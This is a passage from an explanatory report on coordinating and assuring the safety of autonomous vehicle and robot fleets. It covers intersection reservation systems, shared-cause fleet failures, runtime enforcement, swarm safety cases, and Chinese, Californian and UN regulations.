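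In Dresner and Stone's first simulations, in which cars could only drive straight on, the system performed 200 to 300 times better than traffic lights on their measure of delay. A driver who arrives at a random moment at a light that is red for 30 seconds of every minute waits 7.5 seconds on average, and a delay 250 times shorter would be 0.03 seconds. The ratio is this large because the cars lose almost no time, which is realistic only while the junction has spare capacity.

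Michael Levin, Stephen Boyles and Rahul Patel showed in 2016 that traffic lights can cause less delay than reservations in some road networks. If a junction serves requests in the order they arrive, cars from a quiet side street can keep interrupting a busy main road. Shorter delays at one junction can also attract drivers to a route that becomes congested further on, as the new link did in Braess's network. In the same study, however, reservations worked much better than lights on central Austin's street grid.

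When traffic is light, cars can coordinate their crossings without a computer at the junction. In 2008, Mark VanMiddlesworth, Dresner and Stone described a system in which cars do this by messaging each other directly. In simulation, it caused less waiting than stop signs at small junctions but was unsuitable for large, busy ones. A computer at the junction is therefore worth its cost mainly where many cars compete for the same tiles of road.

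The biggest practical obstacle is that human drivers can't make a reservation or keep to one precisely enough. Dresner and Stone therefore added traffic lights for human drivers and let automated cars cross on red if they had a reservation. Guni Sharon and Stone reported in 2017 that this improved on ordinary lights only when about 90% of the cars were automated. Their revised system detects where human-driven cars are, so it can use gaps that the earlier version kept clear for them. It reduced delays for automated cars even when they were a very small share of traffic.

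If the connection fails, a robot using the virtual traffic lights receives no stop command, so it carries on and relies on its own collision avoidance, which risks a deadlock in the middle of the intersection. A car in Dresner and Stone's system must wait until it receives a reservation, so a queue can form outside the intersection.

### Small teams of real robots

The clearest results in these studies come from adding a limited central decision to robots that otherwise plan for themselves. The elected leader raised the success rate by 13 percentage points on unchanging tasks, and the virtual traffic lights raised it by up to 15. Neither test included a fully central planner running the same software, so the results show that some central coordination can be better than none, but not how much is best.

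Almost all the evidence comes from simulation. Yu and colleagues tested three real robots together, with eight trials for each method. The trained Qwen3-4B models succeeded in all eight and the GPT-4o models in five, but no centralised method was tested for comparison. Gupta and colleagues demonstrated their system on two walking robots and, separately, on a few small wheeled ones, but did not compare it with an alternative. Khatana and colleagues' only physical test used a single drone, so it did not involve coordination. Stone's group tested reservations with one real car among simulated ones.

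The larger experiments did not compare centralised and decentralised arrangements. The trial on Interstate 24 had 100 cars but no matching fleet without the central Speed Planner, and the simulations with 10,000 warehouse robots compared central planners only with each other. A warehouse operator could run a fairer test by switching the same robots between the two arrangements on alternate shifts, with similar orders and the same limits on messages and computing.

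## How can a whole fleet be shown to be safe?

Companies that build driverless cars usually present their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. A safety case for one car treats the surrounding traffic as part of that environment. But a fleet changes the traffic, so an argument that holds for each car on its own may not hold for the whole fleet.

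Suppose a car stops in one of two lanes going the same way. Its safety case may accept this because other drivers can use the second lane. Traffic stops completely only if another car stops there too:

P(both lanes blocked) = P(first car stops) × P(second car stops, given that the first has)

The last factor might be one in a thousand if the second car has a human driver, but it is close to one if that car has the same software and has just lost the same phone network. A single car's safety case may also depend on drivers going round it when it stops, which Waymo's own cars failed to do near the Presidio.

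### A hundred cars and one cause

Suppose each of 100 cars stops in traffic once every 1,000 hours, for six minutes. The stops may be independent, or a shared cause may stop every car at the same time.

| | Independent stops | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| A given car stops | Once in 1,000 hours | Once in 1,000 hours |
| At least one car stops | Once in 10 hours | Once in 1,000 hours |
| Three or more stand still at once | About once in 23 years | Once in 1,000 hours |
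| All 100 stand still at once | Practically never | Once in 1,000 hours |

In real fleets, some stops affect one car and others have a cause shared by the whole fleet. Suppose each of 100 cars stops once in 1,000 hours (about six weeks) of continuous operation. If 1% of each car's stops have a shared cause, all 100 cars stop together about once in 11 years. Adding cars to a test does little to reveal such a rare event, because 100 cars running for 1,000 hours provide 100,000 hours of evidence about how a car drives but only 1,000 hours of evidence about the fleet. If an event has not happened in a time T, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/T. To show that the whole fleet stops less than once in ten years, a company would therefore have to run it for about 30 years without such a stop. Because such a long test is impractical, the company also needs evidence from the fleet's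 design and from deliberate tests of shared failures.

### Promises checked in advance

Designers can write assume-guarantee contracts between the vehicles and check them all before the vehicles start. As with separate shields, the proof covers only what the designers put in their model.

A contract can limit the damage from a shared failure even when the cause is unknown. Suppose a narrow street can hold two stopped robotaxis and still leave room for a fire engine. The company creates two permits for the street, and each car must hold one to enter and return it only after leaving. No more than two robotaxis can then be stopped there at once, whether by a flood, a faulty update or a lost connection.

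Under the limit, a third car must take a detour even when the street is clear. A car that loses its connection before it gets a permit also needs somewhere else to wait. The contract doesn't cover a rival company's cars, so two fleets with two permits each could leave four cars in the street.

Adalat and colleagues' 2026 program for checking promises could in principle verify a scheme like this, but they have tried it only on small simulated teams.

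### Corrections during operation

Runtime enforcement monitors vehicles' plans while they operate and changes a plan only if it would break a safety requirement. Raju, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2019), in *Online Synthesis for Runtime Enforcement of Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, give each robot its own enforcer, a program that can change only that robot's path:

1. Robots within a set distance of each other form a communication group. Robots further apart belong to the same group if a chain of others connects them.
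2. Every robot in the group knows the others' planned paths for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the paths conflict, the robots' priorities determine whose path must change, and that robot's enforcer searches for a safe one.
4. The priorities change over time, so every robot eventually gets the highest.

The fourth step prevents starvation. Raju and colleagues prove that a robot's greatest possible deviation from its original plan grows only in proportion to the number of robots. Each robot's computing time grows at most with the square of that number.

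With 50 robots on a 50-by-50 grid, the method took only a few seconds per robot each time it detected a possible collision. Computing a central shield in advance was intractable for more than four robots on a 5-by-5 grid. Four robots can be placed on the small grid in 303,600 ways, and 50 robots can be placed on the large one in about 10¹⁷⁰ ways.

This comparison is weak evidence about central control, because the central shield had to cover every situation in advance, while the enforcers dealt only with conflicts that arose. A central planner can also deal with conflicts only as they arise, as PIBT does. A few seconds is also too long for cars in traffic.

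The guarantee depends on the robots communicating their planned paths and agreeing on the priority rule, so a radio failure could disable the protection everywhere at once. The method also covers only "local" requirements, which hold for the whole system if they hold in every communication group. A ban on two robots entering the same cell is local, but a limit of five stopped cars in a district is not, because two groups could each have three stopped cars without either breaking the limit.

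### Failures in a simulated fleet

In a simulation, engineers can cause failures that it would be irresponsible to cause on a real street. A simulation of a robotaxi service has to include the phone network, the dispatcher, the remote assistants and the emergency hotline as well as the cars. Engineers can then cut the network in one district, switch off the traffic lights or give every car the same faulty map, and measure how long an ambulance takes to get through.

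Fleet simulations have to make failures coincide deliberately. If connection failures are simulated separately for each car, 100 cars will practically never lose contact together, and the simulation will repeat the mistake in the single-car safety case. A simulated network failure should affect every car that uses the network, as well as the staff trying to help those cars.

A single simulated power cut that traps an ambulance reveals a weakness, provided the model is realistic. Good results are harder to interpret. If 300 simulated power cuts, varied at random in time, place and extent, all end well, the 3/T rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such power cuts would end badly. This result doesn't cover floods, and it holds only if the simulated remote assistants work as fast as the real ones. A company could check this by sending its assistants a sudden burst of practice requests.

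### A safety case for a swarm

ISO's safety standards for robots cover individual machines but not the group behaviour of a swarm, according to *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Wilson and colleagues, 2023). *AERoS* adapts guidance on machine learning into a process for building a safety case for a swarm. Its example is a swarm that stores and fetches jackets at public events with 50 to 10,000 guests.

| Stage | In the cloakroom |
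|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Identify hazards, such as robots blocking an important path, and describe the room and the robots |
| 2. Safety requirements | Set limits for the swarm, with and without faults |
| 3. Data | Decide what each robot can know and which conditions the tests must include, such as sloping floors and failed radios |
| 4. Model of the group's behaviour | Choose rules for individual robots that should produce the intended behaviour |
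| 5. Verification | Test that behaviour against the limits from stage 2 |
| 6. Deployment | Put the behaviour into service on the real robots |

Each stage also adds a part of the safety case, linking a claim about the swarm to the evidence for it.

The second stage includes requirements that no test of a single robot could check. Away from the delivery area, every robot must move at least once every 100 seconds. A separate requirement is that no more than 10% of robots may stand still there at once, counting any that have not moved for 10 seconds. If six robots in a swarm of 50 all pause there for 30 seconds at the same time, the swarm exceeds the 10% limit even though each robot meets the 100-second requirement.

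Another requirement allows only five robots at a time to request help from a trained person, so the designers must decide in advance what a sixth robot that needs help should do. This problem became urgent for Waymo during the San Francisco power cut.

The example limits still leave gaps. Five stationary robots out of 50 could block a doorway without exceeding the 10% limit, because the percentage doesn't depend on where they stand. The requirements for communication failures are based on 10% of the robots losing contact, but a shared software fault could affect all of them. Abeywickrama and colleagues had a safety engineer review the requirements and checked all but one of them in a simulated laboratory 4 metres square. The queues that would form at an event with thousands of guests may not appear in a room that small.

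### What counts as unsafe

Whether a company has to consider blocked streets depends partly on how it defines safety. ISO 26262, a standard for failures in road vehicles' electronic systems, defines harm as injury to people and links hazards to malfunctions. A robotaxi that stops in front of an ambulance because its software cannot determine how to proceed may be working as designed, so the stop may not count as a hazard under the standard.

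Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that such definitions are too narrow. They cite 74 reports from San Francisco's fire department of robotaxis interfering with its work, and a mass stranding of the operator's cars when a concert overloaded the phone network. They would define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, including limits on patterns of losses. Their definition of loss covers harm to the public from side effects such as blocked roads, and their definition of risk explicitly includes losses that occur together.

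A low total risk would not be enough under this definition. In one of their hypothetical cases, automation halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 100 people a year died before automation, including 20 pedestrians, 50 would die after it, including 40 pedestrians. Many people would reject that result despite the lower total. The same reasoning applies to a fleet that rarely crashes but blocks fire engines.

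Koopman and Widen suggest simple constraints that don't require vehicle designers to analyse every hazard in a city. Examples are leaving the traffic lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, and avoiding a road where another robotaxi is stuck. A car can follow the first rule using its own sensors, but the second usually requires information from the rest of the fleet.

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, goes further than ISO 26262. It counts damage to property and the environment as losses, considers a system's overall risk, and requires companies to monitor safety indicators after launch. But it lets the writer of the safety case define what "safe" means for the "item" being assessed. Koopman and Widen take the item to be the vehicle and its supporting infrastructure, which would include the phone network and the remote assistants, though they acknowledge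 other readings are possible. A company that chose a narrower reading could leave much of the fleet out of its safety case.

*Controlling interactions with other systems*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, sets two objectives for anyone assuring a robot or autonomous system. They must identify how its interactions with other systems could lead to unsafe behaviour, and then manage those interactions. The other systems may be autonomous or manually controlled, so the objectives cover a robotaxi's interactions with others in its fleet, cars from a rival fleet and human drivers.

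Written rules can conflict in the same way as machines. In *Safety, complexity and automated driving*, Burton, McDermid and colleagues (2021) compared Britain's smart motorways with rules for automated lane keeping. On these motorways, a red X above a lane means drivers must leave it. The lane-keeping rules didn't cover the sign or require a car to be able to change lanes. A car could therefore comply with them but be unable to leave a closed lane, and every car of the same model would have the same problem.

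### Rules for vehicles and rules for fleets

China has issued a mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. It applies to passenger and goods vehicles that can drive themselves under set conditions, with or without a person ready to take over, but not to automated parking (Xinhua, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). A driving system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver, according to Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026). The standard also specifies when and how a vehicle must make a fallback stop.

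The provision most relevant to the stoppage in Wuhan concerns lost connections. 凤凰网科技 reported in July 2026 that the draft submitted for approval required the on-board system to manage on its own when the connection was unstable or remote assistance failed. TechNode confirms that the final text covers remote assistance, but its summary doesn't mention this clause, so the final wording may differ. An earlier draft allowed remote assistance when the system couldn't cope, for example after a collision or malfunction, according to Sidley's *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026).

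Some local rules apply to the fleet's operator. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, describes Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles, in force since 30 October 2026. California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, introduced duties for driverless-car companies from July 2026. The table applies these rules to 100 cars losing their connection at once.

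| Rule | Applies to | Effect if 100 cars lose their connection |
|---|---|---|
| China: drive as safely as an attentive person and, according to the approval draft, cope on board if remote help fails | Each vehicle | Every car should handle the failure sensibly, but many may choose the same stopping place |
| Shanghai: send staff to an immobilised driverless car within 15 minutes | The operator | The operator may need enough crews for 100 cars |
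| Shanghai: one remote safety officer per car, or per three cars with approval | The operator | At least 34 officers are on duty but can't reach the cars |
| California: a voice link from each car to a remote operator | Each vehicle | The link may fail with the network |
| California: keep an emergency phone line, and direct the fleet to leave or avoid a closed area within two minutes of an official message | The operator | The company receives the message but can't pass it on |

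The operator's duties help most when the connection works. For example, emergency services can keep robotaxis away from a fire by sending the company one message, called an emergency geofence, instead of dealing with each car. But the geofence may cause a jam if every car leaves by the same street, so the company should test its response with a full fleet. When the connection fails, safety depends mainly on what each car can do alone.

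The standard of an attentive driver also doesn't cover mistakes that 100 copies of a program make together, because it compares one car with one driver. It does support requiring each car to cope with a lost connection using its onboard systems, since a person whose phone loses its signal normally keeps driving.

UN Regulation No. 185 and UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 likewise set requirements for automated driving systems in vehicles. China's industry ministry says its standard covers the core technical requirements of the global regulation, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*. In November 2026, seven parties including China, the European Union and the United States asked for permission to prepare amendments to both UN rules. The amendments, whose final drafts are due by January 2029, could add requirements for fleets.

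### Cost, secrecy and surprises

Showing that a fleet is safe can take a lot of work. Twenty kinds of shared failure can occur in 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each combination may need hundreds of simulated runs. Regulators could reduce this work by basing the requirements on fleet size, since 20 cars can block far fewer streets than 2,000. Companies can also reduce it by using limits that apply whatever the cause of a failure, such as permits for narrow streets.

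Companies may also object to disclosing the evidence, because it reveals their staffing and the weaknesses of their software. They could show it in confidence to a regulator or an independent assessor. The Chinese standard combines a review of the manufacturer's safety documents with tests by third parties. Secrecy is a bigger obstacle when two rival fleets share a street, because neither company can simulate the other's cars accurately without their software. The companies could instead exchange a short contract stating, for example, how much room a stopped car leaves and what it does without a connection. An assessor would still have to test whether the cars comply with the contract.

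The most serious objection is that nobody can list every interaction in advance. Burton and colleagues define a complex system as one with some behaviour that people couldn't predict even if they knew the parts and how they interact. Rare hazards also add up: if a fleet faces 1,000 different hazards, each expected once in 1,000 years, one will occur every year on average, and eliminating any one of them will barely change that rate.

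But some apparent surprises are foreseeable. In 2024, the year before the San Francisco power cut, Koopman and Widen asked what would happen to robotaxis if a natural disaster cut communications or power to the traffic lights.

For hazards that nobody foresees, Burton and colleagues recommend resilience, the ability to keep operating safely when something unexpected happens. A fleet operator can gain some resilience by limiting how many cars a single mistake can affect. If it installs an update on 10 of its 100 cars first, and a fault appears before the other 90 receive the update, the fault can stop only those 10.
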